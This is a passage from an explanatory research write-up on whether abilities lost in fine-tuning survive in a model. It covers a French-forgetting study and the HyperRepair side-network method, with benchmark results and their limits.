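The grammar experiment is strong evidence that a behaviour can disappear long before the information behind it, but much weaker evidence about how long that information lasts in a large model. The experiment's tuning ran for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining, whereas SFT for Olmo 3's reasoning model used less than one per cent as many tokens as pretraining. By that comparison, ordinary tuning would end well before the information was lost.

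A test with real text was less reassuring. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million parameters for 100,000 steps on documents that mixed English and French, then tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100 of tuning. After about step 100, a thousandth of the length of pretraining, its internal activity began to differ less between coherent French sentences and the same words in random order.

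Copies taken by step 100 regained French almost immediately when the team retrained them on both languages. Copies from step 1,000 took almost as long to relearn it as a control model trained only on English took to learn it, so they had lost most of their head start. Both still learned French faster than a randomly initialised model, so knowing English alone helps a model learn some French faster.

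The team also tuned two small Qwen coding models to use only one formatting style, and saw the two timescales in only some cases. All these experiments narrow the original text without adding anything new. When the researchers replaced some of the grammar's rules with new ones, the model went through a different cycle of forgetting and relearning, which they left for later study. The results therefore apply more directly to a model tuned on a narrow part of what it already knows than to one that has to learn new medical rules.

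### What HyperRepair recovered

If an ability survives tuning, a small correction might be enough to restore it. HyperRepair, from Tang and colleagues, leaves the tuned weights frozen and attaches a side network, about 0.13% of the model's size. The side network reads the model's internal activity and adjusts it just before the output:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · h_side.

The gate λ(x) should be near 1 for general prompts and near 0 for prompts from the tuned domain, where the repair should leave the model's behavior unchanged. The network that generates these repairs learns from nine other tuned models and needs only 150 general prompts to compare a new model with its parent.

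The main test used six tuned models whose domains were new to the repair system. The parent models averaged 60.2 on 15 general tests, the tuned models averaged 49.6, and the repaired models averaged 56.2. Overall, the repair recovered about 62% of the average loss, with about 78% recovered for the Qwen models and about 50% for the Llama models.

These are some of the results for two models tuned to classify contract clauses. Each cell gives the score of the parent, then the tuned model, then the repaired model:

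| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 51.4 → 53.8 → 65.4 | 54.7 → 40.1 → 49.5 |
| MMLU | 71.8 → 55.0 → 62.9 | 64.0 → 28.1 → 28.4 |
| MATH | 39.3 → 3.6 → 39.4 | 19.9 → 0.0 → 10.8 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 → 22.0 → 34.8 | 36.6 → 0.0 → 14.6 |

The Qwen model regained all the points it had lost in mathematics but less than half of those it had lost in coding. The Llama model regained almost nothing on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25.

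These results do not show that the lost abilities had survived. The researchers trained the repair system on labelled examples for all 15 general tests, mostly from the tests' own training sets, so the repair could have added new abilities as well as restored old ones. The science scores suggest that it did add some. Tuning had not lowered the Qwen model's science score, yet the repair raised it to 14 points above the parent's. Most of the repair was also not specific to what each model had lost. When every Qwen model received the same correction, the average general score was only 2.24 points lower than with the full repair, which had added about 7.2 points.

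The recovery in mathematics probably drew on surviving ability, since a side network this small is unlikely to solve competition problems alone. The Llama model's MMLU score doesn't prove that the ability was erased, because a different repair might have worked. Attaching the same kind of repair to the untuned parents would show how much of the gain comes from new teaching. *Spectral Unforgetting* uses only the weights of the parent and the tuned model, so it needs no labelled examples, but restoring some of the parent's weights may also put back an ability that tuning had erased.
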